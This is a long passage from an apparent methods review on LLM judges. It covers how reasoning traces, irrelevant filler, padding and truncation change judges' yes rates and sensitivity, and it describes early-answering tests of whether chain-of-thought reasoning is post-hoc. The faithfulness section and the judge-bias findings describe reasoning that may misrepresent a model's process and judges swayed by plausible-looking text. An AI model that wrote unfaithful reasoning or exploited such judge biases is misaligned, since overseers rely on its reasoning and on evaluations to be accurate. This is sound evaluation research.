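When most answers to a set of mathematics problems are right, a judge's agreement with the correct verdicts can rise because it says yes more often. Qwen3-8B got 94% of GSM8K right. When it judged those answers, seeing the traces raised its yes rate from 74.0% to 99.0% and its agreement from 75.2% to 94.6%. A judge that said yes to everything would have scored 94%. Of the 30 wrong answers, Qwen3-8B accepted 12 without the traces and 26 with them.

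Tu and colleagues removed this problem by using a balanced set of 70 right and 70 wrong answers to MATH-500. Adding the traces raised the number of right answers Qwen3-8B accepted from 62 to 70, and the number of wrong answers from 37 to 59. Agreement fell by ten percentage points. Sensitivity may have risen, from about 1.1 to 1.5 with the loglinear correction, but the second figure depends heavily on the correction because there were no misses with the traces. If sensitivity did rise, the reason may be that a written derivation gives a judge something to check, unlike a recollection of when a car went on sale.

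### Different traces, opposite effects

Claude's yes rate halved when the text was lengthened, which is evidence against the idea that added length pushes judges towards yes. The drop is hard to explain by saying that Claude is a strong judge and resists the effect of length, because its yes rate rose when the traces came from DeepSeek-V3.1.

DeepSeek answered 46.4% of the Natural Questions items correctly. When the judges saw only DeepSeek's answers, Claude accepted 48.8% of them, GPT-4o 52.8% and Qwen3-8B 46.6%. Adding DeepSeek's traces raised these figures to 69.8%, 91.6% and 94.2%. Sensitivity fell from 2.59 to 0.42 for Claude and from 2.50 to 0.68 for GPT-4o. The share of wrong answers that Claude accepted rose from 12% to 63%.

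The same judge therefore became much stricter after reading one model's traces and more lenient after reading another's. Tu and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek's traces look plausible and well structured even when the answer is wrong. They didn't test this explanation against other differences between the two sets of traces. Length could be one of those differences, but the paper doesn't report it. The comparison does show that adding reasoning doesn't always make a given judge more inclined to say yes.

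Adding a trace to the judge's prompt adds facts, doubts and a line of argument as well as length. The instructions also changed slightly, because the prompt with the trace had an extra sentence explaining which part was reasoning and which was the answer. Comparing results with and without the trace can help decide what to show a judge, but it can't show whether length contributed to the difference.

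### Sentences that have nothing to do with the question

To get closer to the properties of the trace that matter, Tu and colleagues kept the trace and inserted four true statements into it. They concern the Earth's orbit, the freezing and boiling points of water, the number of bones in an adult and the largest ocean and tallest mountain, and run to about 60 words. In the terms used here, this is filler. The statements went either at the start of the trace or at the end. The experiment used a different selection from Natural Questions, in which 44.8% of Qwen3-8B's answers were right. The figures are yes rates in per cent:

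| Judge | Answer only | With trace | Filler at the start | Filler at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 63.0 | 91.0 | 61.0 | 86.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 62.8 | 87.4 | 58.0 | 81.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 79.4 | 85.0 | 74.8 | 88.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.8 | 97.2 | 92.8 | 95.4 |
| GPT-4o | 50.6 | 48.6 | 18.4 | 39.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.2 | 24.4 | 1.0 | 1.8 |

For Qwen3-8B, adding filler to the start of the trace lowered the yes rate by 30 points, cancelling the whole increase that the trace had produced. This happened even though the trace was longer and still contained all of its original reasoning. The same filler at the end lowered the yes rate by only 5 points. Both versions have the same length, so length cannot explain the 25-point gap between them.

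These results are evidence against the idea that a longer trace is enough to get a yes, but they don't show that length has no effect. Sixty irrelevant words also interrupt the trace, and a judge may treat a remark about the Earth's orbit as a sign of confused reasoning. If length added a few points and incoherence took away thirty, the result would look the same. The one increase in the table, Qwen3-32B's 3.8 points with filler at the end, is too small to show that length does have an effect.

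Varying the amount of filler would make the test more informative about length. Tu and colleagues always inserted four statements and varied how many were false. With all the filler at the start, one false statement lowered Qwen3-8B's yes rate from 61.0% to 58.8%, and the version labelled as entirely false lowered it to 47.6%. True filler therefore accounted for most of the 43-point fall between the intact trace and that last version. GPT-4o, however, said yes more often in the version labelled as entirely false (23.4%) than in the one labelled as having three false statements (7.8%). Mislabelling may partly explain this, because the "entirely false" passage in the paper's appendix correctly names the Pacific as the largest ocean, and the passage before it does not.

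The paper gives only yes rates for the insertions, which generally aren't enough to separate sensitivity from criterion. DeepSeek-V3.1's result is extreme enough to be an exception. With filler at the start, it accepted 1.0% of all answers, so even if every one of those was right, it rejected about 98% of the right answers. Anyone who pads traces to control for length could make a judge nearly useless and would see only a lower yes rate.

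### Padding that stays on the subject

Padding that elaborates on the answer avoids a sudden change of subject. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash answer 50 questions briefly and then expand each answer without adding new facts. The short answers averaged 64 words and the expanded ones 178. Five judges compared the two versions of each answer and could choose either one or call a tie. A tie was the expected verdict, since both versions were meant to have the same content.

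The bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the longer answer minus the share in which it chose the shorter. It runs from −1 to +1. With a plain prompt, Llama 3.3-70B scored +0.44, Claude Sonnet 4 scored −0.12, and the other three judges scored in between.

All five are also among the 21 judges for which *Reliability without Validity* found almost no length bias. That audit measured how strongly a judge's choice between two answers correlated with their difference in length. It used ordinary, unpadded answers from MT-Bench.

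| Judge | Padded pairs, plain prompt (score) | Padded pairs, detailed prompt (score) | Unpadded pairs (correlation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | +0.56 | 0.0011 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.32 | 0.0025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.36 | 0.0009 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.28 | 0.0031 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.14 | 0.0035 |

The difference in scale between the two measures explains very little of the gap. If a judge never calls a tie and every pair differs by the same number of words, a bias score of 0.44 is also a correlation of 0.44. Varying the length differences would lower the correlation somewhat, but not to anywhere near 0.001.

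How the pairs were built is a better explanation. Soumik tried to keep quality equal within each pair, so that any preference could count as bias. MT-Bench answers come from different models and differ in quality, and the correlation does not adjust for this. Suppose the longer answer is worse in 60 of 100 pairs. A judge that always chose the better answer would choose the longer one 40 times. If a bias towards length made it choose the longer answer in 10 of the other 60 pairs, it would choose the longer one 50 times. Its overall preference for length would then be zero, and the correlation would not show the bias.

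Where longer answers are better, an unbiased judge should show a positive correlation between length and its choices. A correlation near zero therefore indicates an unbiased judge only if length and quality are unrelated in the material. With 2,391 pairs, a correlation has a standard error of about 0.02, so none of the 21 values differs measurably from zero, and the ranking of the judges in the last column is meaningless. The audit shows that length was a poor predictor of these judges' choices on MT-Bench. But it switched off or restricted built-in reasoning in the models that have it, so the result may not hold for judges that reason before choosing.

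In 16 of the 50 padded pairs, the answer meant to be expanded came out shorter than the original. Soumik kept these pairs and scored them by actual length, so their "longer" answer is the one that was supposed to be brief. Gemini wrote all the padding, and a judge could prefer it because it explains things better. The paper gives no confidence intervals for the bias scores. With 50 pairs, a difference of 0.12 amounts to six pairs, and the 95% margin could be as wide as 0.28 either way. Llama's and Gemini Pro's preferences for length are therefore clear, but Claude's preference for brevity could easily be chance.

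Claude's preference for brevity also disappeared when the prompt changed. Under the detailed prompt, judges had to give a step-by-step analysis and scores on five criteria, including completeness. They saw each pair in both orders, and differing verdicts counted as a tie. All five judges leaned towards the longer answer under this prompt. Asking only for step-by-step analysis also moved Claude to +0.06 and GPT-4o to +0.26. These shifts may be partly noise, but they make it hard to treat "prefers brevity" as a fixed trait of a model. They also show that asking a judge to write more does not correct its preference for longer texts. Soumik found no prompt that reduced the preference in every judge.

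In other pairs, the shorter answer was a complete answer with content removed. The judges nearly always chose the complete one, so even those that didn't reward padding could detect missing content. Four of the five judges favoured markdown, with headings and bullet points, over the same content in plain prose, and this preference was stronger than any they showed for length under the plain prompt. Longer answers often have more of this formatting, so a comparison can isolate the effect of length only if the formatting matches.

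Neither audit reports a yes rate, but Llama's score can be roughly converted to one. If Llama never called a tie, its score of +0.44 means that it chose the longer answer 72% of the time, as if the padding had added about 0.8 standard deviations of evidence. If the same boost applied to separate verdicts and the threshold stayed the same, a yes rate of 50% would rise to nearly 80%. But a judge that is given only long texts might also raise its threshold, which would make the increase smaller.

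### Yes/no verdicts on wordy rewrites

Wang and Reid collected separate verdicts on short and long versions of the same reasoning to check their own materials. In the second half of their study, they took a model's trace and had either the same model or Qwen3-32B rewrite it several times concisely and several times at length. Before they used a rewrite, two validators gave a yes/no verdict on whether it still expressed the same facts, operations and intermediate values as the original.

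One validator was the Qwen3-Next-80B judge that also matched plans in the first half of the study. It accepted the wordy rewrites more often than the concise ones, by between 2 and 34 percentage points depending on the benchmark. The other was an algorithm that compared the calculations in the two texts. On arithmetic benchmarks, it accepted the wordy rewrites less often, by a reported 18 to 32 points. In the paper's GSM8K example, it accepted 28.8% of the concise rewrites and 12.9% of the wordy ones, a gap of 15.9 points, which is slightly below the reported range.

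The algorithm is not neutral, so some of the difference may come from it rather than from the language model's bias. It is a logistic regression trained on another language model's labels, and one of its six inputs is the ratio of the two texts' lengths. If wordy rewrites failed more often in its training data, it could learn to penalise length directly.

The language model's higher yes rate might also be partly correct, because a concise rewrite can drop a step from the original that a wordy one would have room to keep. If 70% of the concise rewrites and 80% of the wordy ones were equivalent to their originals, a perfect judge would show a gap of 10 points. Without a trusted verdict on each rewrite, nobody can calculate hits and false alarms, so the data don't show how much of either gap is error. But the two gaps cannot both be right, so at least one of the validators must respond to length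 or to something that comes with it.

The disagreement affected Wang and Reid's measurement of whether a model answers more accurately when it continues from a wordy trace than from a concise one. On GSM8K, with Qwen3-30B as the answering model, the wordy traces raised accuracy by 2.1 points among the rewrites the algorithm accepted and lowered it by 1.9 points among those the language model accepted. When they used only rewrites that both validators accepted, the typical effect was about half as large, and no clear effect reversed direction. A judge whose yes rate depends on length can therefore distort an experiment even if its verdicts are not the outcome being measured.

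General leniency in the judge distorted the results far less. On three benchmarks without arithmetic, Wang and Reid replaced the Qwen judge with Yi-1.5-9B, which accepted 90% to 95% of rewrites where Qwen had accepted 60% to 76%. The extra acceptances were split about evenly between concise and wordy rewrites. The estimated effect of wordiness kept its sign in all 24 comparisons and changed by less than one percentage point in 18 of them. A researcher who checks a judge before using it as a filter should therefore compare its yes rates for short and long texts, because the overall rate is a poor measure of length bias.

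### People reading longer explanations

Human readers are an obvious comparison, because a judge that reacts to length as people do may be responding to something people value. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 24 people to evaluate ChatGPT's answers to 15 questions from a modified test of critical thinking. One question was whether a statement about free speech depends on a particular assumption. Each answer contained a step-by-step analysis and a yes/no conclusion, in 42 to 150 words. Participants said whether each answer was correct. Eight were, and in the other seven the researchers had planted a wrong conclusion after sound reasoning.

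The study reports accuracy, estimated by a regression, for short, medium and long responses. Subtracting the accuracy on wrong responses from 100% gives the share of them that people accepted, and so sensitivity and criterion:

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes to correct responses | 71.5% | 81.1% | 79.5% |
| Yes to wrong responses | 75.5% | 45.8% | 69.3% |
| d' | −0.12 | 0.99 | 0.32 |
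| c | −0.63 | −0.39 | −0.66 |

People accepted most responses, right or wrong, at every length, except for wrong responses of medium length. They could not tell right from wrong with short responses and did only slightly better with long ones. Friedman and colleagues had predicted an advantage for medium length because they thought a little explanation helps people think and too much overloads them. If they are right, length affects how well people tell right responses from wrong ones, which is a different effect from the shift in criterion that traces produced in Qwen3-8B.

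The evidence for an advantage at medium length is thin. The regression estimates accuracy on wrong responses at 54% for medium ones (interval 36% to 71%) and 31% for long ones (interval 17% to 49%). The study sorted the 15 finished responses into thirds by word count rather than assigning lengths to questions, so each question appeared at only one length and the seven wrong responses were split among three groups. Each accuracy figure for wrong responses therefore depends on only two or three questions, and a single easily spotted error among the medium responses could produce the advantage. A stronger test would use short, medium and long versions of every response and show each version to different people.

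The planted errors were also unusual in that the reasoning was sound and only the conclusion contradicted it, so a careful reader could find the error by comparing the last line with what came before. In the Toyota trace, by contrast, the wrong date runs through the reasoning and the conclusion follows from it. The longest response in the study had 150 words, fewer than the average padded answer in Soumik's pairs, so the results are weak evidence of how people would cope with a trace of several thousand words.

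## Giving a judge text that has been cut off

A researcher can also match lengths by shortening the long texts instead of padding the short ones. The quickest way is truncation, which keeps the first part of a text and discards the rest. In the invented example, where the new traces averaged 900 tokens and the old ones 400, the team could cut every new trace at 400 tokens and run the judge again. If the yes rate for the new traces then fell from 67% to 50%, the same as for the old traces, the team might conclude that the extra length had caused the additional yes judgements.

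A lower yes rate after truncation wouldn't show that length drives the judgements, because truncation changes more than length. It removes content from the end of a trace, where the conclusion usually appears, and leaves a visible break, often mid-sentence. Old traces that were already under 400 tokens keep their endings, so most of the breaks are in the new traces. The yes rate could fall because the traces are shorter, because they contain less information or because they stop abruptly.

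The cut-off penalty is the part of the change caused by the text visibly stopping early, rather than by its shorter length or lost content. It is easy to confuse with a deserved penalty for incompleteness. When the question is whether a trace reaches the right answer, "no" is the correct verdict if the cut has removed the answer, but the cut-off penalty is at work if the answer is still there and the judge says no because the last sentence stops halfway.

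A judge's reaction may be reasonable. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that responses close to their token limit were almost always wrong, because the model had run out of tokens. A broken ending is therefore a fair sign of failure in ordinary outputs, but not when an experimenter has cut the text, and the judge isn't told which case applies.

Losing content can also shift the verdict either way. Tu and colleagues show the judge the answer separately from the trace, so the judge would still see the answer, 1958, if the Toyota trace were cut. A cut just before the aside about 1957 would remove the best reason to doubt that answer, and the yes rate might rise.

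Alyosify, Imbabi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Truncation*, measured how much content a cut removes. They ended the answers of three small models early, then used a language-inference model, which estimates whether one text implies another, to score how well each shortened answer covered the sentences of the original. Full coverage would be 1, but the originals scored 0.96 to 0.99 against themselves. Removing 12% of one model's tokens lowered its coverage to 0.89, and removing 29% of another's lowered it to 0.75, so coverage fell almost in proportion to length. In eight answers examined closely, the cuts removed 56 sentences, all of them new material, and left all 12 repetitive sentences in place. Seven of the eight cuts fell mid-sentence. These were ordinary chat answers, and a cut may remove more repetition from a trace that keeps returning to the same date.

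### Answers that ran into a token limit

Judges often read truncated text by accident, because developers limit how many tokens a model may write. DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, came across this while testing an AI coach for dental hygiene students. They trained two small models to give feedback on clinical scenarios, and five judges scored the feedback. One of the models, Qwen3-8B, reached the limit of 1,536 tokens in 35 responses. DeShong and colleagues compared the scores of these responses with those of 365 whole responses from the same versions of the model. Most scores run from 0 to 1. For hallucination, the judge gave a yes/no verdict on whether the response contained an invented claim. Each cell gives the figure for truncated responses and then for whole ones:

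| Judge | Instruction following | Relevance | Correctness | Completeness | Yes to hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.636 / 0.816 | 0.607 / 0.990 | 0.743 / 0.799 | 0.800 / 0.854 | 23% / 20% |
| Granite-4.2-30B | 0.693 / 0.864 | 0.979 / 0.992 | 0.936 / 0.935 | 0.914 / 0.947 | 6% / 4% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.629 / 0.992 | 0.629 / 0.998 | 0.883 / 0.926 | 0.892 / 0.939 | 23% / 15% |
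| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.271 / 0.955 | 0.436 / 0.981 | 0.814 / 0.838 | 0.829 / 0.846 | 51% / 18% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.714 / 0.991 | 0.479 / 0.988 | 0.636 / 0.679 | 0.807 / 0.781 | 49% / 32% |

All five judges gave the truncated responses lower scores for instruction following, by between 0.171 and 0.684. Nearly all of these responses had given their feedback and then run on into repeated, unrelated or fabricated text until they hit the limit. The limit was three times the median length of the responses in the training data, so the truncated responses were probably among the longest in the set. The judges may have marked them down for the extra text, in which case they would have done so even if the responses had ended neatly.

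The other columns fit this explanation. A cut should lower completeness more than any other score, yet completeness fell by at most 0.054, and correctness changed just as little. These results make sense if the model had finished its feedback before it started to run on. GPT-6.1 Sol even scored the truncated responses slightly higher on completeness, at 0.807 against 0.781. DeShong and colleagues call this a failure of the judge, but if the feedback was complete, the judge had no reason to lower the score. The difference could also be chance, since there were only 35 truncated responses, they covered a different mix of scenarios from the whole ones, and the study gives no confidence intervals for this comparison.

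Only the hallucination column has yes/no verdicts. Claude said yes to 51% of the truncated responses and 18% of the whole ones. If the two groups are treated as separate samples, that gap is nearly four standard errors. GPT-6.1 Sol's gap is just under two, and the other three judges' gaps are small enough to be noise. Many of Claude's extra yeses may well be correct, because some of the run-on text was fabricated.

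Truncation was far more common in *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* (Garg and Sagtani, 2026), which concerns systems that send each question to the cheapest model able to answer it. Four Gemma 4 models each answered about 52,000 questions. Token limits cut off 65% of the responses to MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and 57% of those to MedQA, a medical one. The judge, also a Gemma 4 model, scored each response 0, 1 or 2, with 2 reserved for answers that were "correct and complete" and 1 for incomplete ones. A judge that applied this rubric strictly would deny full marks to a truncated response even if the right option appeared before the cutoff.

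Garg and Sagtani report that truncated responses typically scored 0 or 1, but their totals imply that a good number still got full marks. The judge gave full marks to 65.5% of the MedQA responses, averaged over the four models, but only 43% of the responses were complete. Even if every complete response got full marks, the other 22.5 percentage points must have come from truncated responses, so about four in ten truncated responses got full marks. The same calculation for MMLU gives about a quarter. Both figures are minimums and assume that the truncation rates cover all four models' responses.

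The judge may not have detected the cut, or it may have treated any response that named an option as complete. A program could extract an answer letter from 88% to 95% of the MMLU responses, depending on the model, so most of the truncated ones must have contained a letter. Some of those letters may have been options the model was still discussing.

Truncation alone cannot explain why the judge was strict on MMLU and lenient on MedQA compared with the answer key, because token limits had cut off more than half of the responses on both tests. For the largest model, the judge gave full marks to 58.3% of MMLU responses, while 82.1% of those with an extractable letter had the right one. On MedQA, it gave full marks to 88.8%, while 83.3% had the right letter. Garg and Sagtani attribute the leniency to the larger models' confident medical prose.

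### The same text, whole and truncated

A better comparison gives the judge the same text with and without the cut. Soumik took 25 thorough answers averaging 485 words and cut them at sentence ends to an average of 182. As with the padded pairs, the judges could choose either version or call a tie. Across five judges and three prompts, they chose the complete answer in 88% to 100% of pairs, though with only 25 pairs, 88% means there were three in which the judge didn't choose it.

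The complete answer always came first, so a judge that favoured the first position would have done well. But the detailed prompt showed each pair in both orders, and accuracy with it was also between 88% and 100%, so position does not explain the result.

A preference for length could explain why a judge chooses the complete answer over the truncated one, because the complete answer was always longer. Soumik's padded pairs are a useful comparison because their length ratio is almost the same. The padded answers were 2.8 times as long as the originals, and the complete answers were 2.7 times as long as the truncated ones. With a plain prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 showed no preference for the padded answers but chose the complete answer in all 25 truncation pairs, so something besides length must have decided its choices. Llama 3.3-70B preferred the longer answer in both sets, so length remains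 a possible explanation for its choices.

The missing content probably decided Claude's choices. The truncated answers had lost about 60% of their words, which is reason enough to prefer the complete version, and none of them stopped mid-sentence. The experiment therefore shows that judges rightly penalize incomplete answers, but it provides little evidence about the effect of breaking off mid-sentence. A choice between two texts also doesn't show how the yes rate would change.

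Pall (2026), in *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation*, compares yes/no verdicts on the same answers before and after cut-off text was restored. Twelve models answered questions about Indian financial regulation, and phi4-mini, a small Microsoft model, judged whether each answer matched a reference answer. The judging program had, without notice, cut questions at 600 characters, references at 300 and the models' answers at 500. Pall removed these limits and re-judged the 449 cases in which the reference or the answer had been cut. The verdict changed in 52 of them, about one in nine. Of these, 19 went from incorrect to correct and 33 from correct to incorrect.

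Restoring the text lowered the yes rate by about three percentage points. If the judge had been penalising broken text, the rate should have risen. The evidence is weak either way, because a split at least as uneven as 33 to 19 would occur by chance about 7% of the time.

Cutting the reference might also produce extra yeses, because a judge that sees only the first half cannot notice that an answer contradicts the second half. The 52 changes include cases with a cut reference as well as a cut answer, so they don't measure how the judge treats cut answers. Some of the restored answers were still incomplete because another program had shortened them when saving them. Of the 4,128 saved answers that the judge read, 554 were exactly as long as that program allowed.

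### Isolating the break

None of these studies isolates the penalty for being cut off. In the dental responses, the break is accompanied by unrelated text. In the routing study, incompleteness is a fault under the rubric. Soumik's cuts removed most of the answer, and Pall's cases include both cut-off answers and cut-off references.

To measure the penalty, an experimenter needs two texts with the same content and nearly the same length, only one of which breaks off. One way to make them is to take a complete trace and add the first few words of another sentence to a copy. For example, the copy of the Toyota trace could end with its conclusion followed by "The first shipment of". If the yes rate drops, the unfinished sentence is the cause.

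Even in this test, a judge could reasonably answer no, because models sometimes change their answer late in a trace and the missing continuation might have done the same. The added words should therefore not hint at a reversal, as "But wait" would. The experimenter can also show the final answer separately, as Tu and colleagues do, to make clear what the judge is meant to evaluate.

Hits and false alarms can also help show whether a judge is reacting to the broken text or to the lost content. A judge that only penalises broken text will give fewer yes judgements to right and wrong answers alike, which is a shift in criterion. Losing content removes evidence, so it should make right and wrong answers harder to tell apart, which is a fall in sensitivity. This test is not conclusive, because a missing conclusion could also reduce yes judgements for all answers.

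How a judge should treat a truncated solution also depends on the wording of the question. If an evaluation asks whether the solution is "correct and complete", the judge should reject one that stops before the end, so a lower yes rate for truncated solutions is not a sign of bias. If it asks whether the stated answer is correct, the judge should ignore a cut-off that comes after the answer.

### Repairing the comparison

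Cutting at the end of a sentence, as Soumik did, is the simplest repair. It removes the most obvious sign of a break but doesn't restore the conclusion. A trace that begins with a plan to cover three cases but stops after the first is still visibly unfinished, even if its last sentence is complete. Finding sentence ends automatically is also error-prone. Alyosify and colleagues' sentence splitter sometimes cut inside "e.g." or a decimal number, and traces full of equations and lists would probably cause more of these errors. The lengths also no longer match exactly, though they differ by at most one sentence.

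The experimenter can also tell the judge that the text was cut on purpose and that it should evaluate only what it can see. The judge then has no reason to treat the break as a sign that the model failed. But the notice also draws attention to the break, and a generous judge might fill in the missing part and accept an argument that the text never completed. The notice also changes the prompt, and Soumik's padded pairs showed that a different prompt can change how a judge responds to length. Giving the same general notice with every text, for example that some texts have been shortened, keeps the prompts equal. Running the judge on uncut texts with and without the notice measures the notice's own effect.

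If only the long texts have breaks, the experimenter can cut the texts in both groups. Żatuchin (2026) did this in *System Attribution in LLM Brand Recommendations* with saved answers from five AI systems. The study used a statistical classifier that counts short sequences of characters, rather than a language model judge, to identify which system had written each answer. In one part of the collection, 83.1% of the answers from Gemini 3 Flash stopped mid-sentence, compared with 2.2% of those from GPT-5.2, so a classifier could have recognised Gemini from its broken endings alone.

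Żatuchin therefore cut every answer to its first 800 characters, which removed the ending from all but 24 of the 5,028. The classifier identified the right system 97.84% of the time, against 98.14% with the full text, so its accuracy hardly depended on the endings. After the cut, a classifier given only the length of each answer did no better than always guessing the most common system.

This worked because an answer's style is already visible in its opening lines, but a judge that has to decide whether an argument holds usually needs to read the end. Cutting every trace to the same length also removes a larger share of the longer ones. If the team in the invented example cut all its traces at 300 tokens, the average old trace would lose a quarter of its text and the average new one would lose two thirds. Cutting every trace in half would remove equal shares, but the new traces would still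 be more than twice as long as the old ones. And if the cuts are so severe that the judge rejects nearly everything, the two yes rates will converge near zero whatever caused the original difference.

When the truncation was accidental, researchers can drop the truncated texts, but the result then depends on which texts they drop. All 35 truncated responses in the dental study came from one of the two models. The version of that model trained on 2,000 examples produced 24 of them in its 200 responses. The judges rated the other model clearly higher on relevance and instruction following when these 24 were included, but neither difference met the study's standard once they were dropped. Dropping them gives a cleaner comparison of the feedback itself, but it hides a real fault, since the model failed to stop when it had finished.

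Selection can also discard many questions. Pall kept only questions on which no model's saved answer had reached its length limit. Just 13.4% of the answers had reached it, but each question had twelve answers and one was enough to exclude it, so 190 of 344 questions remained. The main result did not change. The model that came last when a program compared its answers with the reference text still came last, with 70.0% correct on the remaining questions and 71.2% on all 344.

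Żatuchin's collection was less balanced. Of the 1,107 incomplete responses, 1,065 came from Gemini, so keeping only complete ones would remove very little from the other systems. The token limit also left 136 of GPT-5.2's answers empty, mostly on questions that needed long answers. When GPT-5.2 did answer those questions, its median answer had 4,104 characters, compared with 2,654 on the other questions. Keeping only complete texts therefore tends to keep the questions with short answers.

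Researchers also have to decide what counts as complete. Żatuchin's main test counted an answer as complete if its last character could close a sentence, bracket, quotation or table row. By that test, 9.2% of Gemini's answers about Christmas gifts were incomplete. A stricter test, which also rejected answers ending in a colon or in closing formatting marks, raised that figure to 39.4%. Whichever test researchers choose, this repair only removes accidental breaks, so long and short texts still differ in length.

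The most thorough fix is to replace the truncated text with a short text that has a proper ending. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) did this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, where two models argue for opposing answers and a judge picks one. They enforced word limits by rejection sampling, discarding any argument that was too long and generating another until one fit. They truncated an argument only if this failed, and they marked the cut, so most of the arguments the judge read were short but complete.

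But rejection sampling changes which texts the judge sees. That is acceptable in a debate, because both sides must argue within the same limit. In a study of reasoning traces, it would select the attempts that were short to begin with, and Su and colleagues found that a model's shorter answers to a question are more often right. A higher yes rate for the short traces could then be entirely correct.

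Rewriting a particular trace avoids that selection but usually loses content. When Alyosify and colleagues told three models to be concise, the answers became 36% to 50% shorter, but they were different answers that covered less. To find out how much text they could safely remove, the researchers built a tool that hides a sentence only when a language-inference model judges it to be implied by the text already shown. In a large test, the tool hid less than 3% of the text and passed every automatic check, but when the researchers read 936 of the hidden passages, they found that 59% of the removals had harmed the answer.

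When another language model was prompted to judge whether a reader could recover the hidden passages from the remaining text, it output "yes" for about nine in ten of the passages whose removal did harm. A more cautious version of the tool hid about 1% of the text in the largest new test, and about one in ten of its removals still did harm. These tests used general questions, and traces may contain more repetition. Even so, rewriting a trace from 900 tokens to 400 will almost certainly remove some content, and an automatic check may not detect the loss.

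Truncation is still useful as a comparison for such rewrites. Alyosify and colleagues define the "truncation baseline" for a shortened version of n tokens as the first n tokens of the original answer. Suppose the team rewrites 900-token traces in 400 tokens and also cuts the originals at 400. If the judge accepts the rewrites more often than the truncated copies, length cannot be the reason, because each pair has the same length. The difference must come from the content the rewrites kept, how they are written, or the abrupt ending of the truncated copies.

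Other controls from Alyosify and colleagues can help narrow this down. One deletes randomly chosen sentences until the answer reaches the same length, and another deletes the longest sentences first. Both usually leave the ending in place. If a judge accepted these shortened traces more often than truncated ones, that would suggest the ending matters, either because it contains the conclusion or because the judge notices when it is missing. Gaps in the middle of an argument could also make a judge less likely to accept it, much as irrelevant facts did in Tu and colleagues' experiment. Alyosify and colleagues measured how much content survived, not whether a judge would say yes.

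## Cutting a model's own reasoning short before it answers

When researchers cut a model's own reasoning short, the model has to answer from the reasoning that remains, so there is no separate judge who might penalize the reasoning for being cut off.

Early answering measures how a model's answer depends on how much of its reasoning is left. Researchers let the model write a full trace and record its answer. They then cut copies of that trace at set points, such as every tenth of its length. After each cut, they add text that closes the reasoning and ask for the answer. They plot how often the answer at each cut agrees with the answer after the full trace. All the cuts come from one trace, so the question and the approach stay the same along the curve.

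### The original test

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, introduced early answering to test whether a model's written reasoning affects its answer at all. They gave a 175-billion-parameter chat model eight sets of multiple-choice questions and collected 100 traces per question. The traces averaged four sentences, which is short by current standards, so the researchers cut each trace after every sentence.

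They summarised each curve by the area above it, which is the average shortfall from full agreement. If agreement is 60% with no reasoning, 70%, 80% and 90% at the quarter marks, and 100% at the end, the area is about 0.2. The measured areas ranged from 0.02 on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, to 0.44 on AQuA, a set of algebra problems. On AQuA, more than 60% of the model's answers were different with the reasoning than without it.

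Lanham and colleagues inferred that if further steps no longer change the answer, "it stands to reason that the produced reasoning is post-hoc", meaning that the model wrote it after the conclusion was settled. They add that such reasoning might still describe the model's process correctly, but that they could not observe that process independently to check.

The inference is weakest on easy questions. The model got 96% of ARC Easy right both with and without reasoning, so the two sets of answers could differ on at most about 8% of questions. A model that can answer a question without reasoning may still rely on its reasoning when it writes it out, so matching answers don't show that the reasoning was unfaithful. The same problem affects the comparison of model sizes. On seven of the eight sets, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter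 model did. Lanham and colleagues took this to mean that larger models reason less faithfully, but a larger model can also answer more questions without needing to reason.

A model's internal activations give better evidence of early decisions. In *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) trained simple classifiers on activations from just before a model began to reason. On most tasks, the classifiers predicted the final answer with a score above 0.9, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) applied early answering to reasoning models and typically found a sharp change from short-lived guesses to a stable, confident answer. These results are compatible because an answer can be predictable at the start and still change along the way.

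### Which part of the trace helps

Agreement doesn't show whether the extra reasoning improved the answer, or whether any effect came from its content or only its length. Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, addressed both questions with five open models. They used GPQA Diamond (198 graduate-level science questions with four options each) and MMLU-Pro (12,032 questions with up to ten options each).

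Qwen3-4B wrote 7,639 tokens of reasoning before answering a GPQA question about which of four planets is densest. Ballon and colleagues cut each such trace at every tenth of its length, closed the reasoning, and had the model produce a single token. They took the option letter with the highest probability as the answer. They used an empty trace to measure accuracy without reasoning.

They then repeated the procedure with three replacements for the partial trace, each with the same number of tokens:

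- The random control replaces the trace with tokens drawn at random from the model's vocabulary. It keeps only the length.
- The swap control uses the start of a trace about a different question. It keeps the length and the look of real reasoning.
- The shuffle control puts the trace's own tokens in random order. It keeps the length and the vocabulary but destroys the argument.

The table gives the accuracy without reasoning and the change, in percentage points, after a full-length trace of each kind:

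| Model | No reasoning (%) | Own trace | Random | Swap | Shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPQA Diamond** | | | | | |
| Qwen3-4B | 30.8 | +23.6 | +4.2 | +3.0 | +9.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 30.8 | +18.2 | +3.7 | +1.9 | +5.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 38.4 | +24.1 | +0.5 | −0.2 | +6.7 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 40.6 | +25.1 | −0.2 | −5.7 | +4.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 42.3 | +30.8 | −3.9 | −3.0 | +0.3 |
| **MMLU-Pro** | | | | | |
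| Qwen3-4B | 40.4 | +29.2 | −0.3 | −6.2 | +6.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 43.1 | +18.1 | +0.7 | −7.2 | +4.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 50.4 | +26.2 | −0.8 | −14.1 | +6.2 |
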